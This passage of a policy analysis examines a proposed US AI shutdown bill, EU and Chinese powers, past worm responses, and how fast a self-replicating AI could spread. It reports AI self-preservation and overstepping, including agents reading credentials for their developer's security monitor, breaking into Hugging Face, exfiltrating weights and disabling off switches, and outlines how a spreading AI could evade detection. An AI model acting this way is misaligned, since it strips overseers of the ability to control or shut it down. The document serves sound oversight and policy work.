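Even without these gaps, DHS would have had to know about the attack in time. On July 20, the day after OpenAI began stopping its agents, it realised that they were responsible, and it would have had until August 4 to report the incident. An order at that point could have done little more than require OpenAI to prove that it had found every version of the prototype.

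The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn about it, and they might test less if every result could lead to a shutdown order. Congress could keep the exclusion and still count any attack on a computer outside the test as an incident. Congress would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally.

### A danger that someone finds before an incident

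If government testers found that a model already on sale could break into a power company's control systems, but nobody had used it that way yet, DHS couldn't order a shutdown, because the bill requires it to determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill also doesn't count it as an incident when a model hides its abilities in a structured test.

The June order shows that this gap matters. Lieu argues that the government "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and that his bill would provide a proper procedure, but the bill would probably have given DHS no power to act in this case. Amazon's researchers had only shown that people could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the public evidence includes no deaths, no deception by the model and no sign that it had a goal of its own. Even if the bill had been law, the Commerce Department might still have used export controls.

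Under the bill, CISA would have to consider requiring tools for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, and companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that DHS identifies as risky. But the bill gives the government no clear power to make a company use those tools or suspend those accounts before an incident has happened.

The bill is also weak on deliberate misuse. If criminals used a hosted model to do $40 million of damage to hospitals, that would be below the bill's limit. DHS could argue that the model was out of control because its developer never intended it to pursue the criminals' goals, but a court might disagree because the model did what its user asked.

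### Stolen and open-weight copies

A shutdown order to the developer wouldn't stop a stolen copy of its model. DHS probably couldn't order the thieves to shut it down either, because they are unlikely to earn the required $500 million from it.

It is less clear whether the bill covers open-weight developers. A company that only publishes files for download may not be offering the "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" that the bill requires. CISA could change the definition to include such a company, but the company would still have no way to turn off other people's copies. Lieu seems to have had mainly hosted models in mind. In an interview quoted in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argued that the bill was urgent because of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models".

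The bill could help while a theft is under way, because a model that gets access to its own weights without permission counts as a covered incident. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to learn of the theft, consult two other officials and send the order before the copying finished. One terabyte of weights (a trillion numbers at one byte each) takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, or a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. A developer's automatic limit on how much data can leave its network would protect the weights much better.

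Another idea, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is to make AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Cancelling the authorisation would also stop a stolen copy of the model, if it ran on such chips. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass it, and the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate. Chips already sold without the mechanism would keep working.

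### A model just under the cost threshold

Laws usually measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Lieu and Moran chose a dollar figure, so the number of operations it corresponds to depends on the chips and on what they cost to rent. The conversion is:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600)

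cost = chip-hours × rental price per hour

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, then 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $139 million.

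The next table adds a newer chip that is two and a half times as fast and rents for $4 an hour. In the last row, the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed. The rents are assumptions for illustration.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Cost | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 69 million | $139 million | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
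| Newer | 10<sup>15</sup> | 28 million | $111 million | 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Newer, less precise arithmetic | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 14 million | $56 million | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The threshold is therefore near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but two models trained with the same number of operations could fall on different sides of it. A developer could also deliberately stop spending at $99 million, giving up about 1% of the computing power that $100 million buys. This would make almost no difference to what the model can do.

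In the table's second row, cutting the rent from $4 to $3.50 an hour lowers the cost from $111 million to $97 million. The bill refers to the "prevailing market price" but doesn't specify whether that means the price during training or today. If it means today's price, a fall in prices could put a dangerous model outside the law even though the model hadn't changed.

CISA would also have to decide which spending counts toward the threshold. A developer might spend $60 million on a basic model and another $60 million on training it to work as an agent, which would exceed the threshold only if both stages count. A company could spend far less by training a small model on the answers of a larger one that somebody else paid to develop.

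A cost threshold spares small companies and is easy to check against a cloud bill, but it is a poor measure of danger, especially as developers learn to build more capable models with the same number of operations. CISA can correct for this in the annual update by considering what models are able to do, provided it can test their abilities and keep up.

### The European Commission's power

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The request must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article doesn't require an incident to have happened first. The Commission could therefore make a request about a model that had alarmed its testers but hurt nobody, which is its main advantage over DHS under Lieu's bill.

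The article calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its turnover under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same maximum as for breaking the law's other rules. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the top American penalty. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

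The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI stopped its agents. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, did not change these powers. It put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems made by the same company as the model they run on, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so one office can deal with both a model and its developer's chatbot. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management. The omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. For many of these systems,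 including safety components in power and water networks, the rules now start in December 2027.

The Commission would probably be too slow in an emergency. Article 93 has no emergency procedure and no deadlines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission opened several cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act but fined nobody in the first year. He also considers the AI Office badly short of staff and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

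A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep running the model for customers elsewhere. A model that was attacking computers could continue to do so from servers outside the EU. The Commission's power is better suited to taking a risky product off the market than to stopping an AI system immediately.

### China's power to suspend a service

Under China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Breaking the rules on content or data can be enough for a suspension, even if the company hasn't caused an accident.

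These rules apply to services for the public in China and exclude companies that only develop or use a model internally. They would probably not cover a similar break-in to July's in China, involving an unreleased model in a private test. The American bill and the EU's law have much the same gap.

### Objections to a government kill switch

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when Lutnick sent his order, and even if the two were unrelated, a company in that position would have reason to worry. Lieu's bill offers some protection by requiring DHS to identify an incident, act proportionately, report to Congress and defend itself in court if the company sues. But the officials DHS must consult also work for the president, and the fourth category of incident is vague enough to cover many ordinary mistakes. A company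 could lose its main product for weeks before a judge ruled. Congress could reduce this risk by making orders expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extends them.

Attackers might also take over a developer's shutdown controls or trick someone into using them. Developers can already turn off their servers, so this risk exists without the bill. Under the bill, the developer would carry out the shutdown order, so DHS would have no remote controls for attackers to steal. The risk would grow if developers made shutdown faster and more automatic. A hostile government could then set off false alarms to take a rival country's best models offline. Attackers could also forge a DHS order, which a developer could guard against by calling DHS back on a known number.

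The attacker could also be the AI system itself. Semafor points out that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore keep its shutdown controls on separate machines with separate passwords. A model can't prevent a shutdown if someone outside its reach can cut the power to its servers, but it may have copied itself elsewhere by then.

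DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to carry out its orders. Inspections and fines would help if a company delayed, but they would be less useful if it mistakenly believed it had stopped every copy, as OpenAI did.

Paul's objection was about the services that a shutdown would stop. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill most wouldn't, because their software wouldn't earn $500 million a year. But that software might run on a covered model, and without a fallback it would fail when the model was shut down. CISA would have to consider such failures when writing its rules, as well as the possibility of switching to an earlier version of the model. The clause on emergency orders mentions only the nature and immediacy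 of the incident, so DHS could shut down a model without first finding out which hospitals use it.

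## Programs that spread by themselves: how past worms were stopped

A shutdown order works only on computers that its recipient controls. A worm runs on thousands of strangers' computers, so past worms are the closest precedent for an AI system that has spread beyond its developer. Here is how people responded to four of them, with times measured from each worm's first appearance:

| Worm | Who did most of the work | First effective step | What they could control | What limited the worm |
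|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | University programmers | About 13 hours | Their own computers | Software fixes and disconnection |
| Slammer, 2003 | Network operators | Within an hour | Their own network equipment | It ran out of computers to infect |
| Conficker, 2008 | Technology companies and domain registries | A few months | Domain names | Its author lost the main way to send commands |
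| WannaCry, 2017 | One researcher | About 7 hours | One domain name | A check in the worm's own code |

No government order ended any of these outbreaks.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of November 2, 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and laboratories. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the press estimate of 6,000 infected machines but also cites a Harvard researcher who thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

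The worm was easy to notice because it overloaded the computers it infected. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that a copy normally checked whether another copy was running on the same machine, but one in seven skipped the check. Copies piled up until some machines crashed. Staff at the University of California, Berkeley, spotted the unusual load soon after 10 p.m., about five hours after the worm's first known run. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have gone undetected for weeks.

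Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm's code and wrote fixes. Berkeley emailed the first fix at 5:54 a.m., but it blocked only one of the ways the worm spread, and Purdue found that afternoon that the worm had reinfected patched machines. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

The fixes travelled more slowly than the worm. Many universities had disconnected their computers to protect them, so those universities couldn't receive the emails explaining what to do. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning took almost 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland.

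The government acted mainly on its own networks. At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, the Defense Communications Agency cut the email links between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, its military counterpart. It restored them the next morning. Experts at a review meeting hosted by the National Security Agency concluded that government staff had otherwise played only a small role.

GAO found that users hadn't known whom to tell about the worm. Within days of the outbreak, a confidential memo urged the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create a response team staffed around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November. CERT could coordinate a response and recommend fixes, but it had "no authority" to make anyone follow its advice, GAO noted.

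### Slammer

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes.

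The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, small enough to fit in a single packet of data, which an infected computer could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. After about three minutes, it was trying 55 million addresses a second, and its traffic was clogging the networks it needed to spread. The congestion knocked out cash machines, caused airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, even though the worm carried no instructions to damage anything.

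Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the kind of traffic that Slammer used. One of them, Call (2003), told other operators in *New worm / port 1434?* that the worm made up almost 20% of his traffic. He said he had filtered it out wherever his network met the outside world, which he could do without anyone's permission.

However, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore's group, found that the filters did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every computer it could. The filters did relieve the congestion, and they caused unusually little disruption because few important services depended on the traffic they blocked. If Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm.

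### Conficker

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and joined them into a *botnet*, a set of computers that take commands from an attacker. Every day, each copy calculated a list of domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there.

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere worked out how Conficker generated its domain names, so they could register them before the worm's author did. The first two versions each generated 250 names a day. At first the researchers bought the names like any other customer, but CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) explains that registering all 500 would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm survived.

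The Conficker Working Group formed in early 2009. According to Route Fifty (2011), it brought together more than 30 companies, domain registrars, universities and agencies, including the FBI. The group had no legal power over anybody. It asked the registries, which manage endings such as .com and .fr, to block the domain names that Conficker used.

Conficker's author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day. At the earlier prices, buying them all would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. SecurityWeek reports that the names used 103 national endings. Most of the registries for these endings had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, and local laws made it difficult for some of them to block names.

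The group still managed it. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how the group sent 110 registries a monthly list of names, covering several months ahead, and used automatic checks to find any name a registry had missed. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

The Department of Homeland Security paid for a study of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the working group thought its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. It also never identified the author.

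Blocking domain names was only partly successful against Conficker, because later versions could pass instructions directly from one infected computer to another. In April 2009 the worm's author used this route to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on some of the machines.

### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

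Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about $11, hoping to count the infections. The worm was programmed to stop if that domain answered, so most new infections ended about seven hours after the outbreak began. The check may have been a crude way to detect researchers' test computers, some of which answer every request.

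Hutchins was quick and skilful, but also lucky. He didn't know what registering the domain would do, and a different worm might have been programmed to delete files when the domain responded.

The domain also didn't unlock anyone's files or fix the flaw, and it couldn't protect computers whose networks blocked the connection to it. Other versions of WannaCry soon appeared that checked a different domain or none. In August 2018, 15 months after the outbreak, a variant halted production at several plants of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

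### How much time does a responder have?

A simple worm spreads according to an equation that biologists also use for epidemics. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver applied it to Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 web servers in July 2001.

Let *a* be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected. Let *K* be the number of new computers that one infected computer reaches per hour at the start, when almost every target is still clean. Then the share grows at this rate:

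da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The *a* is there because more infected computers find more victims. The (1 − *a*) slows the growth later on, when most attempts hit computers that already have the worm. This is called the *logistic equation*. If the worm starts on one of *N* vulnerable computers, the time it takes to reach a share *a* is:

t = [ln(N − 1) + ln(a / (1 − a))] ÷ K

Staniford and colleagues estimated that *K* was about 1.8 per hour for Code Red. Suppose there are 360,000 vulnerable computers. To reach 1% of them, the worm needs (12.8 − 4.6) ÷ 1.8, or about 4.6 hours. The other times follow in the same way:

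| Share infected | Computers | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,600 | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 36,000 | 5.9 hours |
| 50% | 180,000 | 7.1 hours |
| 90% | 324,000 | 8.3 hours |

More than half of the time the worm takes to reach 90% of its targets passes before it reaches 1%. Someone who notices it at 1% has 3.8 hours left, and someone who notices it at 10% has 2.4 hours. Moore and colleagues give Code Red a longer doubling time of 37 minutes, which would stretch the 3.8 hours to about six.

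For Slammer, *K*, the number of vulnerable computers each infected one could initially compromise per hour, was about 294. At that rate, the equation predicts that the infected share of vulnerable computers would grow from 1% to 90% in 83 seconds. The real worm took longer because it clogged the networks, but it still spread too fast for a committee to meet in time.

A responder can slow a worm by reducing *K*. Code Red stopped spreading on July 19 because it was programmed to, then started again on August 1. By then *K* had fallen to about 0.7, which Staniford and colleagues took as a sign that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers.

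Responders can also clean infected computers. The worm shrinks if they clean the average computer before it has infected one other, which means within 1/*K* hours of its infection. For the original Code Red, that is 33 minutes.

### How fast could an AI model spread?

An AI system that carries its own model has to move far more data than a worm does. The best measurements come from the Palisade experiment in which a small Alibaba model spread through four countries, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told AI agents to break into a server with a known weakness and set up a working copy of a model there. The largest model the agents copied, Qwen3.5-122B, takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer, including the addressing information in its packet.

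The next table gives the time to send one copy at two connection speeds. The second row assumes two bytes for each of the model's 27 billion numbers, and the last row is for a hypothetical larger model.

| What has to move | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds | Any computer with the flawed database software |
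| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | One AI chip with 80 GB of memory |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes | Two such chips |
| Larger model | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | At least seven such chips |

In the experiments, the agent took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. It had to break into a server, move the files, install the software that runs the model and start it. The smaller Qwen model succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. The larger one succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first server. Its copies then succeeded in 9% of their attempts on a second server and 6% on a third, each with a different weakness.

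These results allow a rough comparison with worms. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and a third succeed, so *K* is about 0.33. The last row below uses the 6% success rate instead.

| System | K per hour | Time from 1% to 90% | Average cleaning time needed to shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 294 | 83 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 | 3.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 | 10 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes |
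| AI model, 33% success | 0.33 | 20 hours | 3 hours |
| AI model, 6% success | 0.06 | 4.7 days | 17 hours |

At present, a real AI system would probably spread more slowly than this. Air and colleagues told the agents which server to attack, and each server had one easy weakness, no security software and suitable AI chips. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find such servers, and few computers on the internet have the chips. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main bottleneck.

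The owners of those servers are also easier to contact than the owners of a million home computers. Two of the chips needed for the larger Qwen model rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so someone is usually watching how they are used. A cloud company could look for unexpected models across thousands of its machines at once.

But it might not recognise one, because copying a large model and starting it on a server is ordinary work for an AI company, and the agents in the experiments used several ways to do it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which is far longer than even the 17-hour limit in the last row.

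This advantage for responders will also shrink as small models improve. The 27-billion-number model is already small enough to run on a high-end gaming computer, according to Air and colleagues. Guan and colleagues showed with their laboratory worm that not every infected machine needs to run a model. A worm like theirs could copy a small program to most of the machines it infects and copy the full model only occasionally. Responders could then do the most damage by finding the few machines that ran the model.

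### A small program that calls a hosted model

A worm that queries a hosted model avoids these transfer times. It could be a few thousand bytes long and run on almost any computer, so it could copy itself much faster than the Qwen models did.

A worm that uses an AI model through an account with the model's developer would, like Conficker, depend on a service that someone else controls. The Conficker Working Group needed 110 domain registries to cooperate, but the developer could act alone by cancelling the worm's account.

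The attacker could respond by giving the worm many stolen accounts with several developers. Conficker's author made a similar move by raising the number of domain names the worm generated each day from 250 to 50,000. Developers would then have to share information about the worm's requests quickly enough to close the accounts faster than the attacker could steal new ones.

Cost would be a problem for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the AI Security Institute's test network had a median cost of $168. At that price, one attack from each of the 75,000 computers that Slammer infected would cost $12.6 million. Most attacks on badly protected computers would take much less work and so cost less, but a developer would find it hard to overlook a sudden bill of even $1 million.

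A hosted model might also take hours to produce a new method of attack, which ordinary code could then repeat in seconds. Cutting off the model would stop it from producing new methods, but copies of that code could keep using the last one until people fixed the flaw it relied on.

### Where an AI system would be harder to stop

Each of the four worms used a fixed set of methods, so once people understood those methods, they could write a fix that worked against every copy. Microsoft had published patches against Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry before the worms appeared, but many people hadn't installed them.

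An AI system could look for another way in when people patch a flaw. If a worm depends on one flaw, patching half of the vulnerable computers cuts *K* by half. If an AI system can use four flaws, each on a different quarter of its targets, patching half of the computers with one of those flaws cuts *K* by only an eighth. The system might also find a fifth flaw while people are patching the first.

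How well a spreading system could find new flaws depends on the model it carries. GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown flaws, but it is a hosted model. The models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiments were much weaker, and their targets had common, simple flaws. For now, a system that can run on almost any server is therefore likely to be worse at finding new flaws than the best hosted models.

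Variation would also make an AI system harder to recognise. Slammer's packets were so alike that operators could block them with one rule. In the Palisade experiments, different runs used different file names, settings and ways to transfer the model. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server, though nobody had suggested it. Hugging Face could block such downloads, but this wouldn't affect agents that copied the weights directly.

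An AI system might also avoid attention by spreading slowly. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a worm could hide among normal traffic and take over more than 10 million computers. The Morris worm was noticed because it overloaded its hosts, and an AI agent that understood this could limit how much of each computer's capacity it used. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) speculated that programs could spread gradually through the internet, learn from one another and settle in places where people couldn't remove them. It expected them to slowly clog the internet.

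Slow spread gives responders more time only after someone notices it. In the 33% example, an AI system would take about 14 hours to spread from one server to 100, which is 1% of the 10,000 suitable servers. Those 100 copies would be in different companies' buildings. If nobody had noticed by then, the companies would need much of the 20 hours before it reached 90% to learn what to look for and search their machines.

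### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

AI models can copy themselves in experiments. In 2025, Pan and colleagues got a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model to copy itself in 70% of attempts when they gave it direct access to the target computer. The AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on its tests of the skills involved in self-copying rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

In the 2026 Palisade experiments, models also had to break into a server before copying a model onto it. Hosted models quickly got better at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, completed the task in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did so in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. These models had no access to their own weights, so they set up copies of the larger Qwen model. The experiments therefore show that hosted models can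 install a model on a hacked server, but they didn't test the harder job of stealing the models' own weights from their developer.

Air and colleagues distinguish this ability from a tendency to use it. Their agents copied a model because a prompt told them to. Models have also tried to copy themselves without a direct instruction, but mostly when researchers gave them a strong reason to. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

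Developers have made self-copying less important in their safety policies. Anthropic used to list it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. These changes are harder to defend because the ability is growing quickly.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce by training a new model on its own output instead of copying its weights. Small language models could do this, and over generations they improved and adapted to narrow tasks. Hintze found that the method is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models. A large AI system would therefore still have to copy its weights to spread, so the transfer times above would limit how fast it could do so.

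For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents couldn't make such a deployment robust if the company actively tried to shut it down.

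METR reached this conclusion before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in supports the first part of the conclusion but is weaker evidence for the second, because OpenAI stopped its agents while they were still running on the company's own servers.

No AI system is publicly known to have copied its own weights onto a stranger's computer outside an experiment and continued to spread from there.

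## Removing software from other people's computers

The Conficker Working Group left owners to clean their own infected computers, and many didn't know their computers were infected. In 2011 the US government began sending commands to infected computers, and it has since deleted malicious software from thousands of machines without asking their owners first. Those operations worked because the software accepted commands from anyone who controlled the right server or had the right password, which an AI agent that runs its own model might not do.

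### Coreflood: telling infected computers to stop

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department moves to disable malicious software* (2011) gives a total of more than 2 million by April 2011, when the botnet had been running for almost a decade.

That month, federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil case against 13 unknown people. The court let the government seize Coreflood's command servers and domain names and put its own server in their place. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood from running. This was possible because Coreflood was old and did not verify the source of its commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down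 Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that many newer botnets do.

Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the server had to keep repeating the command to stop. The government could also have sent a command to uninstall Coreflood, but planned to do this only on computers whose owners agreed in writing.

Within ten days, daily contacts from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90%, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Contacts from abroad fell by more than 75%, even though the government wasn't sending the stop command to foreign computers. Most of the decline therefore probably had another cause. One likely cause is that antivirus companies caught up with Coreflood once it could no longer update itself.

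The stop command was still useful because it gave victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and its staff could repair them without data leaking out in the meantime.

### Rule 41: one judge for the whole country

Computers infected with Coreflood contacted the government's server, but investigators who want to go into a computer themselves may need a search warrant. Until December 2016, they generally had to get it from a judge in the district where the computer was. For a nationwide botnet, that could mean submitting identical applications in all 94 federal districts, according to the Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*.

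The Supreme Court approved a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in April 2016, and it took effect on December 1. One judge can now authorise remote searches across the country if three things are true:

- The search is part of an investigation into a violation of 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), the federal law against damaging computers.
- Someone has damaged the computers without permission. Any impairment of a system's integrity counts, so an unwanted program is enough.
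- The computers are in five or more districts.

The law might not cover an AI system that spread without anyone sending it. The part that the FBI usually cites applies to a person who "knowingly" transmits a program and "intentionally causes damage". The other parts require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. If agents escaped from a developer's test and spread, perhaps nobody would have done either of these things.

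A judge would probably sign a warrant anyway in the first days, because the FBI could reasonably suspect a human attacker. The FBI would find that harder to argue once a developer admitted that the agents were its own and had acted without instructions. Congress could fix this by letting judges authorise the removal of any program that damages computers without permission, whoever or whatever sent it.

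### Five operations compared

The next table compares Coreflood with four later operations, using figures mostly from court papers and government announcements.

| Operation | Machines reached | Delay before action | When owners heard | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands | Almost ten years after it began | During the operation | Coreflood itself, until someone removed it |
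| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of servers | 38 days after Microsoft's report | Within days | The original flaw and any other hacking tools |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 2,000 in the US by February 19, and roughly a million worldwide in April | More than three years after early US damage | After police had recorded their addresses | Ransomware and password stealers that Emotet had installed |
| KV botnet, 2023–24 | Hundreds of routers | More than six months after a public warning | About eight weeks later | Outdated routers that hackers could infect again |
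| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 computers and networks | 11 months after a company found the server | Up to four and a half months later | Infected USB sticks |

In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. They left *web shells*, small scripts that let them return. Microsoft reported the attacks on March 2, and many server owners removed the web shells that month. Hundreds remained, partly because each had its own file name and location.

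The FBI knew the web shells' locations and passwords. According to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021), the FBI signed in to each shell, copied it as evidence and used it to send a command that made the server delete the shell. This went well beyond the Coreflood operation, because the FBI entered the machines without waiting for them to make contact and deleted files without the owners' consent. The FBI didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in.

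**Emotet** was malware that spread through spam and installed other criminals' software. In 2017 it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks. In January 2021, police outside the United States got into Emotet's servers and replaced one of its files with their own. Infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update and then contacted police servers instead of the criminals'.

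FBI agent Newman told the court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) that more than 45,000 American computers appeared to be infected with Emotet. After 25 days, only about 2,000 had received the police file, because a computer had to be switched on and reach the right server. On April 25, a timer in the police software uninstalled Emotet from roughly a million machines, but WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) notes some doubt about whether American computers were among them.

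Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon hid their attacks on American infrastructure by using the KV botnet, a network of infected old office routers. In December 2023 the FBI used the botnet's own commands to find infected routers, delete the malicious software and block the hackers' connections. It had tested the commands on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. But restarting a router undid the block, and the manufacturers no longer fixed flaws in these models.

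A judge signed the first warrant on December 6, and the hackers fought back on December 8, spending eight hours trying to infect devices again. They worked for nearly ten hours the next day and one hour on December 11. Lumen, a telecoms company that was watching the traffic, found in *KV-botnet* that they had contacted about 3,000 devices, including a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen blocked traffic to the hackers' servers on December 12 and to replacement servers in January. It judged the main part of the botnet dead, though another part was still running with fewer than half of its former devices.

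**PlugX.** One version of PlugX, which Chinese state hackers used for spying, spread through USB sticks. Every copy contacted the same internet address. Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the server at that address in September 2023, and French police controlled it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself.

The Record reports that Sekoia worked out how to send the command but worried about the legal risks of cleaning other people's computers. The French police took the lead, and the FBI got nine consecutive 14-day warrants for American machines, starting in August 2024. The FBI asked to delay telling owners until January 11, 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change PlugX.

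Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that, outside the United States, 34 countries asked Sekoia for data on their infections and 22 were interested in removing them, but only ten did. Those ten sent 59,475 removal files to 5,539 addresses, more than ten per address. Either many computers shared an address or some kept getting reinfected from USB sticks.

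### The operations of 2026

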